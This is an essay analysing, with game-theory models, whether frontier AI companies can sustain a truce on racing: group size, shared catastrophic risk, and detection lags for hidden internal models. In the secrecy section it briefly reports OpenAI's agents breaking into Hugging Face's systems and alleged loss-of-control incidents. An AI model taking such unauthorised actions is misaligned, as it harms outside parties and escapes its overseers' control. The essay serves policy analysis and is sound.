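A company well ahead of its rivals can delay the frontier of AI capability by itself, but only until one of them catches up. The delay is as long as its lead or its pause, whichever is shorter. A company six months ahead delays the frontier by four months if it pauses for four, but by only six if it pauses for ten. In the last four months of the longer pause, it gives up progress without making anyone safer. A pause by the company in second place has no effect on the frontier unless the leader also slows. This assumes that rivals neither speed up because first place is within reach nor slow down because they had been copying the leader.

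A leader might then make a group privileged, if its share of the gain from a few months' delay is greater than what it loses by delaying. Its lead must be long enough for a useful delay. Amodei estimates that one American company acting alone could gain a few months at most, and that all of them together could gain perhaps 6 to 12 months before the Chinese companies caught up. Anthropic's own delays may have gained a little time this way, but a leader cannot do this again after using up its lead.

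### More companies need more patience

Economists have worked out how the number of companies affects cooperation most thoroughly for price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that matter. Collusion is tacit when firms adjust to one another's conduct without making an agreement.

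In the standard model, n equal firms sell the same product, and in each round customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all of them charge the price a monopolist would charge, they divide the monopoly profit, M, and each gets M/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost M for one round. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost for ever, and nobody makes a profit. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cheating when

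(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With T = M, R = M/n and P = 0, the grim-trigger condition from the previous section requires a discount factor of at least 0.50 for two firms, 0.75 for four, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. Each extra firm reduces what a firm earns by cooperating but not what it can earn by cheating.

Rearranging the formula shows that at most 1/(1 − δ) equal firms, rounded down, can cooperate. For the managers in the previous section's table of response times, δ is about 0.91 if rivals take a month to respond to cheating, so ten firms can cooperate. If rivals take three months, δ is just under 0.75, so three firms can cooperate but not quite four. At six months only two can cooperate, and at a year no truce holds. On this model, a truce between the two leading AI companies could survive slower responses than a truce among all nine American and Chinese developers.

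The model probably overstates what an AI company could gain by cheating, since customers would not all switch to it at once. A smaller gain would lower the threshold. But the model uses the harshest possible punishment, and AI companies that went back to racing might still make money, which would raise the threshold.

### How many sellers can coordinate

A theorem about patience does not show how many firms manage to cooperate when they try. Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, gave a precise theoretical answer, summarized in the subtitle "where 4 are few and 6 are many". In the model, each firm first decides whether to join talks on limiting production. Those that join can then agree on binding quotas, and finally every firm chooses how much to produce. Since firms cannot cheat on the quotas, the only question is whether they join.

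In Selten's units, the highest profit the whole industry can make is 1/4. If all n firms join a cartel, each earns 1/(4n). If one stays out while the others cut production to raise the price, the outsider can sell more and earn 1/16. With four firms, joining earns the same 1/16, so nobody gains by staying out. With five, joining earns only 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out while the others form the cartel.

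Selten assumed that firms in identical positions use the same strategy, and found that a cartel always forms with two to four firms, about 22% of the time with five, and about 1% of the time with six. When a cartel does form among five firms, usually one of them stays out and earns twice as much as each member. Enforceable promises might therefore not be enough for AI companies to cooperate, because some may do better by never promising anything. But the cutoff of five depends on the model's particular costs and demand, and Selten expected it to differ in other markets.

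Laboratory markets are a better guide to what happens when firms cannot sign agreements or talk. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Each subject ran a firm and chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total production rose. The usual benchmark is the Cournot level, which is what firms produce when each maximises its own profit given what the others produce. Firms that produce less than this are cooperating to some extent. There was some cooperation in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce at about the Cournot level. Markets with four or five firms were never cooperative and typically produced at that level or above it.

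The larger groups failed to cooperate even though they had more to gain from it. In Selten's model, full cooperation raises each firm's profit by 12.5% with two firms and by 80% with five.

More time did not help larger groups much either. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds, after earlier research found that results were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became more cooperative. Markets with two firms followed the same pattern. No market with four firms became permanently cooperative, and average production in those markets always stayed above the Cournot level.

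Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several. In one, markets without communication became more cooperative as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. In another, markets with two firms were more cooperative than markets with three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the subjects were managers.

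On this evidence, the five American frontier developers are already too many to coordinate on restraint by watching one another without communicating, and adding the Chinese companies makes it harder. The laboratory firms competed over production, so rivals could take any sales a cautious firm gave up. An AI company that delays a model may also lose customers to a rival, but its restraint reduces a danger to all the companies, a benefit that was absent from the laboratory markets. AI companies can also talk to one another in public, which the laboratory subjects could not do, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

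### Is size really what matters?

Olson's evidence that small groups work better was fairly thin. He cited research on a bank in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14, and an experiment in which groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve. The members were colleagues or children working together, not rivals deciding whether to trust one another.

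Some critics doubt the other half of Olson's claim, that large groups with scattered interests fail to organise. According to Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), Gunnar Trumbull's book on the political power of weak interests led Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution to consider seriously whether Olson was wrong or history had weakened his case. If so, customers or voters might put more pressure on AI companies than Olson would have expected, but the companies would be no better at restraining one another.

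A more damaging criticism is that size itself does not matter. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, Russell Hardin's *Collective Action* argues that Olson mixed up two ways of classifying groups, one by whether any member gains enough to act alone and the other by the number of members. Small groups are often "privileged", meaning that some member gains enough to act alone, and large groups are often "latent", meaning that no member does, but there are exceptions to both.

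The example of the 40% company shows why. Suppose ten more companies join the group and each gains 15 from the original company's restraint. The group's gain rises from 100 to 250, and the original company's share falls from 40% to 16%. But C/V also falls, from 30% to 12%, so the company still acts alone, because its restraint still gains it 40 and costs it 30.

Olson conceded in a footnote that a large group could get a small amount of a public good if the cost did not rise as people joined, but he called the case "surely empirically trivial". He also distinguished between "exclusive" goods, such as a high price, where one firm's extra sales come at the expense of the others, and "inclusive" goods, which more people can share without loss. Firms in a market want fewer rivals, but a cartel generally needs every firm to join because one outsider can take its customers. A group seeking an inclusive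 good usually welcomes members and can often succeed when only some of them cooperate. In the additive version of the five-company example, three companies that hold back together gain 2 each even if the other two race.

The distinction changes how the patience a truce requires depends on the number of companies. Suppose each company's restraint costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every company, itself included, however many there are. The minimum discount factor that sustains a grim-trigger truce is then 0.75 for three companies, 0.50 for four, 0.375 for five and 0.17 for ten. (With only two, a truce leaves both worse off.) The threshold falls because a company that breaks a larger truce loses the restraint of more rivals. In price-fixing, the threshold rises with the number of companies.

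But the result reverses again if the total danger is fixed and divided among the companies. Suppose each company still gains 20 if all of them hold back, so that one company's restraint is worth 20/n to each. The threshold then rises from 0.25 for three companies to 0.375 for five and 0.44 for ten. Whether a larger group of AI companies needs more patience depends on whether each extra company adds new danger, as it does in some models of AI races, or takes over part of the danger that the others would have created. If restraint is a weakest-link good, a larger group also has more members who could each undo everyone else's work.

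## Does a danger shared by all the companies change the sums?

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a company that races gains at its rival's expense. But if racing might cause a disaster that ends the whole industry, a company that races also risks its own business. If it thinks the danger is great enough, it may prefer to hold back as long as its rivals do.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of two leading companies said they held this position, in remarks quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such remarks commit neither company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

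### From a dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) works out how the size and kind of danger change a game between two players. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one in turn. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it, and each process that starts does expected damage r to both players.

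Suppose first that the damage from two processes adds up. A player that starts then gains 1 and loses r, whatever the other does. When r is 1/4, both start and each ends up with 1/2, so neither wants a truce. When r is 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2, though each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises for any r between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/2, a player that starts loses more than it gains, so neither starts even without a truce.

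Conitzer then supposes that either every such process would end in disaster or none would, and nobody knows which, so the damage does not add up. With r at 3/2, if the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. If the rival starts, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. Each wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer the outcome in which neither starts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare.

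This second version is not a prisoner's dilemma for any value of r. If r is below 1, both players start and both gain. If r is above 1, holding back is the better choice when the probability that the other player also holds back is greater than 1/r. That threshold is 67% when r is 3/2 and 33% when r is 3, so the greater the danger, the less confident each player needs to be that the other will hold back.

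But fully sharing the danger removes a reason to hold back alone. When r is 3/2 and the damage adds up, a cautious company holds back even if its rival races. When the damage is fully shared, it races if its rival does, because the risk is there anyway and it might as well have the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. He finds it odd that both would end up lighting candles, and suggests they might do so out of habit because they have always lit smaller ones.

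*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in races where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that adding cumulative risks to a model of such a race could create conditions for cooperation. Part of the difference may be whether a company expects its own restraint to affect what its rival does, which a game with a single choice cannot capture.

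### A model in which firms can respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, X, represents the state of safety research and society's readiness for AI, and rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing.

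The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

A disaster can happen only when D is positive. Its chance per unit of time, called the hazard and written λ, then either stays constant or rises with D. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Only the more advanced firm's capability counts, so a firm that is behind adds no danger by racing to catch up.

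Before any disaster, firm i with rival j earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r, which must be greater than α − β or the total discounted profits from racing would be infinite.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. They can pace, which here means that both advance at speed g and stay at the threshold for ever. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) without any danger. Alternatively, they can both race for ever. With a constant hazard, the value of each path, as a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit, is

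pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

The hazard works like extra discounting, since a firm that may not survive puts less weight on later profits. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 (1/2.5) and racing is worth 0.345 (1/2.9), so both firms are better off pacing.

If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 15% a year, one unit of time is about 21 years, and the hazard of 0.9 is about a 4% chance of disaster each year. Profits would grow by nearly 5% a year if both companies raced and by about half that if both paced. Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has estimated them for real AI companies.

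### Three regions

Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. This is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. But a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, or 1.0. Its own progress slows and the rival's does not. These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

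- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, and it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If the firms did not compete, β would be close to zero, and a firm that preferred mutual pacing would be almost as willing to slow down alone.

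The regions are easier to understand if we first ignore the firms' ability to respond and suppose that each must choose once and for all between pacing and racing. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this simplification, but their profit formula gives the following values for a firm in the example.

| Hazard | Both pace | Race while rival paces | Both race | Pace while rival races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
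| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.294 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

A shared danger therefore doesn't necessarily end the dilemma. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm wants the other to pace but would still gain by racing if its rival never responded. At 1.2, a firm no longer gains by racing if its rival paces.

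Being able to adjust speed also matters at a hazard of 1.2. In the table, both firms racing is still stable, because neither can make the world safer by slowing down while the other races level with it. But when firms can change speed at any time, a firm with even a small lead can stay at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. The leader gains more from this than from racing on, even if the rival never slows down, so racing in every situation is not an equilibrium.

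### When the threat of racing enforces pacing

At a hazard of 0.9, firms need a threat of retaliation to keep pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh show that grim trigger is enough. Cheating would be worth 0.417 to a firm if its rival never noticed. If the rival responds at once, cheating is worth only 0.345, the value of mutual racing, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. If firms can hide new models for a time, the value of cheating lies between 0.345 and 0.417.

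Permanent pacing can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it is worth at least as much as mutual racing at every level of capability the firms would pass through. This condition contains no temptation payoff because rivals respond immediately, so a firm that cheats only replaces mutual pacing with mutual racing. The grim-trigger threshold for the ordinary repeated game does include a temptation payoff, because a cheat in that game can profit for one round before the others respond.

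The threat must also be credible. For their enforcement result, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never goes above the upper cutoff, which keeps racing each firm's best reply to a rival that races. Above the cutoff, a firm with a lead would not want to carry out a threat to race forever. But no threat is needed there, since a firm would be worse off racing against a rival that paced.

The shared danger does not help the firms move from racing to pacing when both are equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, one firm is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival (by 0.1 units of capability). If it slows down and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up and the leader has to resume racing. The leader's payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along, so it should not slow down if it is certain that its rival won't.

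The loss is only about 1.5%, though. If the rival joined it in pacing after catching up, the leader would get about 0.370. Slowing down first is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to join in. This takes much less trust than the weakest-link example in the previous section, because the leader can go back to racing if the rival does not reciprocate. With a larger lead, the leader would have more to lose.

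### When the firms race in every equilibrium

At a hazard of 0.4, each firm's payoff is 0.417 if both race and 0.40 if both pace. A firm can guarantee itself at least 0.417 by racing, so no threat could persuade it to accept 0.40. A firm that races sets the level of the most advanced technology by itself, so the danger is the same whether or not its rival races, and the worst its rival can do to it is race too.

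This rules out permanent pacing, but it leaves room for other arrangements, such as taking turns to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh rule these out as well if

r + λ > (α² + β²) / (α − β).

With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5, so the example's r of 3 is too low, but an r of 5 is enough. When this condition and the low-risk condition both hold, firms that start tied at the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

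The proof compares the firms' total profits. A firm far ahead of its rival earns so much that the two together can make more when one has a large lead than when they are level. Patient firms might therefore gain by taking turns holding a large lead. If they discount the future heavily enough, a lead takes too long to pay off, and total profit is highest when both race. Each firm can guarantee itself half of that total by racing, whatever its rival does, so any other arrangement would leave at least one of them worse off than if both raced.

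Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in the middle region in which two sufficiently patient firms take turns racing and waiting. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they also run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid, so the best arrangement for the two firms may not be the safest for everyone else.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9 is then well inside the region where only pacing is an equilibrium. If g falls to 0.3 instead, the cutoffs rise to 0.7 and 1.4.

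Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed (g close to 1), if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to D. Firms that race are then barely ahead of safety, so the danger builds up slowly.

A higher hazard also favours pacing because it makes racing worth less. Patience helps only if the danger grows as firms pull further ahead, since patient firms then give more weight to the more dangerous years late in a race. If the hazard is constant, r does not appear in either cutoff, because cheating and punishment happen at the same time and racing is equally dangerous at every stage.

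Fudenberg and Koh compare rising hazards with constant ones using the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. In one of their examples, the hazard rises in proportion to D and the effective hazard is 0.9 when r is 3. It would be about 1.1, above the upper cutoff, if r were 2, and about 0.6 if r were 5.

The firms' starting point also matters, because firms already above the threshold remain in danger even while they pause, until safety catches up. With the example's constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would wait if safety caught up in less than about 0.12 units of time, or 2.7 years at a 15% discount rate. If it took longer, both would race. A truce is therefore easier to sustain if the firms agree to it before they have gone far beyond what they know how to make safe.

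### Which assumptions matter most?

To pass the lower cutoff, the yearly chance of disaster must be greater than the yearly profit growth that firms would lose by pacing. If profits would grow at 12% a year with racing and 6% with pacing, firms prefer a truce only if they think racing carries a risk of more than about 6% a year. Companies in a young industry may expect racing to bring much faster growth than this, at least for a few years, so they would have to believe in a correspondingly larger danger before they preferred a truce.

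This is partly because the firms count only their own losses. The model would count a disaster that killed no one and led governments to ban AI, but not one that killed many people and left the industry profitable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, the firms narrowly prefer racing, but they would prefer joint pacing if they counted a further loss, at the time of the disaster, of more than a quarter of the company's value. Managers who care even moderately about what happens to other people, or to themselves, could therefore prefer joint pacing where managers who care only about profit would prefer racing.

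The danger may also be less evenly shared than in the model. If one company's accident ruined only that company, its rivals might gain its customers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who develop unsafely build up a risk of ruin that falls only on them. A player can then protect itself by developing safely, whatever its rival does, but it has less reason to care if the rival develops unsafely than if they shared the danger.

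The model treats the speed of safety progress, g, as fixed, but companies can influence it. Faster progress makes pacing more valuable to both companies, whoever paid for the research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of pacing to each rises from 0.40 to 0.417. Each company may therefore leave the research to the other. Racing could also raise or lower g, since more capable models might help with safety research, but the race draws people and computing power away from it.

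The two-firm assumption may be less restrictive than it looks. If every firm races as soon as anyone departs from the agreed path, each of five firms still chooses between joint pacing and joint racing. Adding firms then does not increase the patience a truce requires, whereas in price-fixing it does. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms will not push the technology past a certain point if each sees at once when the other stops. They say the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it and expects them to stop in turn, until only one remains and it prefers to stop too. But this requires every firm to reason correctly and to trust that the others will, which is a demanding assumption for nine companies in two countries.

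### When firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the true hazard, but real companies have to estimate it. Suppose company A thinks the hazard is 0.9 and company B thinks it is 0.6. A truce can still hold, since both estimates are above 0.5 and both companies prefer pacing to racing. The companies can disagree about the size of the hazard as long as both think it is above the lower cutoff.

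Now suppose that B thinks the hazard is 0.4. B then prefers mutual racing to mutual pacing, so A cannot deter B by threatening to race. Once B races, A values pacing at 0.256 and racing at 0.345, so it races too, even though it believes both companies would be better off if both paced. One sceptical company is enough to start a race, and the others may join in however worried they are.

The difference between these cases is small. At a 15% discount rate, a hazard of 0.4 means about a 1.9% chance of disaster a year, and 0.6 means about 2.8%. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of an AI disaster that precisely, and informed people disagree by far more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% thought an outcome such as extinction or permanent loss of control was at least 10% likely,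 while the rest thought it less likely. The survey asked researchers, not company managers, and it asked about the total risk rather than the risk per year.

A company may also be unsure what its rival believes. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. A rival that thinks the danger is negligible would look just like the crazy type, even though it was acting rationally on its own estimate. Two worried companies could therefore race because each suspects the other is not worried.

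Companies could also agree that the danger is serious but disagree about where the safety threshold is. At an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The whole group was sceptical of going ahead, but the proposed conditions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members differed so widely because they were imagining different scenarios.

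Such disagreement is dangerous under grim trigger. If one company believes that safety research has advanced enough for it to release a stronger model, a more cautious rival may see the release as cheating and start racing. Companies would therefore need to agree on how to measure safety as well as capability.

Agreement about the danger might not be enough either if some companies are ahead of others. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. Winning the race without a pause carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. In one of the settings they plot, winning gives a large advantage but not everything. Their formula implies that a state with a 70% chance of winning would join its rival in a pause if a catastrophe were only 0.09 times as bad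 as winning is good, while a state with a 30% chance would need it to be about 1.5 times as bad. If both think a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the state that is behind races, and the leader races in response. The paper is a preprint about governments, but a company that is behind could have the same reason to accept more risk than the leader.

Because beliefs about the danger matter so much, evidence can partly replace enforcement. In this model, telling a rival about the danger could change what it wants, though doing so is pointless if the rival would race anyway. A company that finds a worrying failure in its own systems may gain by showing its rivals. But the rivals have reason to be suspicious, since a company also gains if it can frighten its competitors into slowing down. They are more likely to believe a test they can repeat themselves, or one run by somebody with no stake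 in the race.

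## Can cheating be seen and answered?

A company's threat to race if a rival does will deter the rival only if the rival expects to be found out. The economist George Stigler's 1964 paper on price-fixing, *A Theory of Oligopoly*, centers on this problem. Firms that agree on a high price can each gain by secretly offering some customers a discount, so a cartel lasts only if its members can catch those that do. Members rarely see the discounts, so when they lose customers they have to judge whether chance could explain it. Stigler noted that a government that buys by sealed bid and then publishes every bid makes it much easier for a cartel to police its members.

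The standard payoffs show how much detection matters. Suppose company B plays grim trigger but notices A's racing with only probability p in each round. Holding back is then A's better choice when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p).

If B always notices cheating, the threshold discount factor is still 0.50. If B has a 50% chance of noticing, it is 0.67, and at 10% it is 0.91. If B never notices, no discount factor below 1 is enough, and A has the same incentive to cheat as in a one-round game.

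### False alarms

Rivals can also suspect a company that has kept its word. Edward Green and Robert Porter model this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Each firm in their model chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which falls if a rival overproduces but also if demand happens to be weak. The firms can keep the price high if, whenever it drops below a certain level, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to cooperating.

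In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all know that any low price comes from weak demand. They still have to fight the price war, because if they excused low prices, each firm would overproduce and blame demand. Porter found that an American railway cartel of the 1880s alternated between cooperation and price wars, although that pattern alone doesn't show that false alarms caused the wars.

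Suppose two AI companies are both holding back, but each round still has a 10% chance of a false alarm, in which something looks like cheating. If one of them races, the chance of an alarm rises to 60%. After every alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds. When δ is 0.9, three rounds of racing are too few to deter cheating, but four are enough. With four, the truce is worth about 25 points to each company, compared with 30 without false alarms, and the companies race in about two of every seven rounds even though neither has cheated. Racing forever after the first alarm would also deter cheating, but would reduce the value of the truce to about 20.5 points.

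If cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 10% to 20%, no period of mutual racing is long enough to deter it. AI companies could easily be in this position. A surprisingly strong new model might mean that a rival broke the truce, found a more efficient method, or had trained the model before the truce began.

### What rivals can see

| | Visible to rivals | Hidden from rivals |
|---|---|---|
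| Releases | Date, price and performance in use | How long the company had the model before releasing it |
| Benchmark scores | Results on public tests, usually within days | Whether the company trained the model with those tests in mind |
| Computing capacity | Large data centres, power connections, announced chip orders | How much of the capacity goes to training and how much to serving customers |
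| Hiring | Job advertisements, well-known researchers who move | Transfers between teams, such as from safety to capabilities |
| Internal models | Whatever the company or an evaluator discloses | How many there are, what they can do and how staff use them |

The last row matters most for a truce, because a company could race for months without releasing anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. For the study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. Fudenberg and Koh cite the report as evidence of the gap between what companies have and what they have released. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, covers at least one model that exists only inside the company,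 according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Rivals would also like to know how much a company's AI is speeding up its own research, since that affects how fast the company could race. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on this. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

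### How long can a company hide its progress?

In the pacing model described in the previous section, firms saw each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which each new model stays inside the company for a fixed time, L, before release. Until then it earns nothing, endangers nobody, and is hidden from the rival. If one firm starts to race, its rival therefore keeps pacing for L units of time. When the rival finds out, it races too, but by then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival never closes because both now advance at full speed.

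With the earlier example's values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9), their formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

This rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 as the lag L grows very long. It equals 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*. Joint pacing can be an equilibrium if and only if the lag is no longer than L*.

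The 0.61 is in the model's units of time, not in years. At the previous section's discount rate of 15% a year, it would be more than a decade, which would make hidden models harmless. But that conversion also implies that profits grow by only about 5% a year when both firms race. If profits instead multiplied by 2.7 each year, 0.61 would be about seven months, but the chance of disaster would be 59% a year. The illustrative numbers don't fit any real company well enough to convert 0.61 into months or years.

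The model is more useful for comparing levels of danger. With the other values unchanged, the longest lag that a truce can survive is:

| Hazard | Longest lag (L*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing survives any lag |

Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the permissible lag in learning about each other's models to about a seventh of its previous length. Companies that see only a moderate danger would need to learn about each other's models almost immediately, while very worried companies could tolerate long delays. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

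The model probably understates the problem of secrecy, because it treats a hidden AI model as doing nothing until release. In practice, a company can use an unreleased AI model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so its lead may grow faster without its rivals knowing. An unreleased AI model can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

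### When rivals cannot see restraint

Secrecy also hides good behaviour. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, August 2026) models two firms whose development creates a danger that ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops can never restart. The paper also considers what happens if its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay.

Suppose the hazard is 2.5, with the same α, β and r. The hazard has to be higher than before to make stopping attractive, because a firm that stops gives up all further growth instead of part of it. Each firm gets 0.333 times its current rate of profit if both stop now, and 0.222 times if both race forever. While a firm that stops first waits for its rival to notice, it loses profits to the rival's better technology and the danger continues.

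If the average delay is 0.1 units of time, stopping first is worth about 0.263, so a firm would do it. If the delay is 0.5, stopping first is worth about 0.196, so neither firm wants to. The break-even delay is 0.25. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although both would have stopped if they could see each other clearly.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a condition on how profits and danger develop, the firms eventually stop if detection is fast enough. But each firm wants the other to stop first, because the one that stops later ends up ahead. The firms therefore go past the point where they would stop with perfect information, by an amount roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

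Faster detection can also backfire when each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A larger improvement restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice quickly.

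The assumption that stopping is permanent is a strong one, since real pauses can end. But restraint is still hard to prove, because from outside, a company that has paused training looks much like one that is training secretly.

### What could rivals do about it?

Detection helps only if rivals have a credible response that hurts the cheat.

**Resuming the race** is the punishment in most of the models, and it is credible below the upper hazard cutoff. It does not undo what the cheat has gained. With a lag of 0.61, the cheat ends up about 0.3 units of capability ahead. During the race that follows, the cheat earns about 36% more, and the rival about 46% less, than each would if the rival were level with the cheat. The punishment also falls on everyone. If one of five companies cheats and the other four race in reply, those four also lose their truce with one another, and the danger the truce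 was meant to reduce goes up.

**Hiring away staff** harms the cheat directly, and the threat is credible because companies gain from hiring good researchers anyway. For the same reason it adds little deterrence, since companies already recruit from each other whether or not anyone has cheated. It would work better if employees preferred careful companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that other companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. A July 2026 statement in favour of pacing, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is some independent evidence that staff care. But a cheat that pulls ahead may be able to offer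 higher pay and more interesting work.

**Public exposure.** Publishing evidence of cheating takes little effort and affects mainly the company accused. But the accuser needs good evidence, and the public has reason to discount accusations from a competitor. The Hugging Face incident suggests that exposure can influence a company. After details of it came out and Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Some of the strongest pressure has come from the state, though. California sued OpenAI in November, and the attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Exposure that works through lawsuits relies on an outside enforcer, which repeated interaction and reputation were supposed to make unnecessary.

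**Withholding safety information.** Companies could stop sharing safety methods or incident warnings with a cheat, but only those they share privately, since anyone can read published research. The threat is also weak, because making a reckless company's models less safe increases the danger to everyone. A company that believed one accident could ruin the whole industry would want the cheat to have its best safety methods.

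None of the four punishments does everything a truce needs. Racing is credible but also harms companies that didn't cheat, while the punishments that fall on one company either happen anyway or depend on people outside the industry. Companies therefore have good reason to work harder on early detection, which can deter cheating even when the punishment is poorly targeted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

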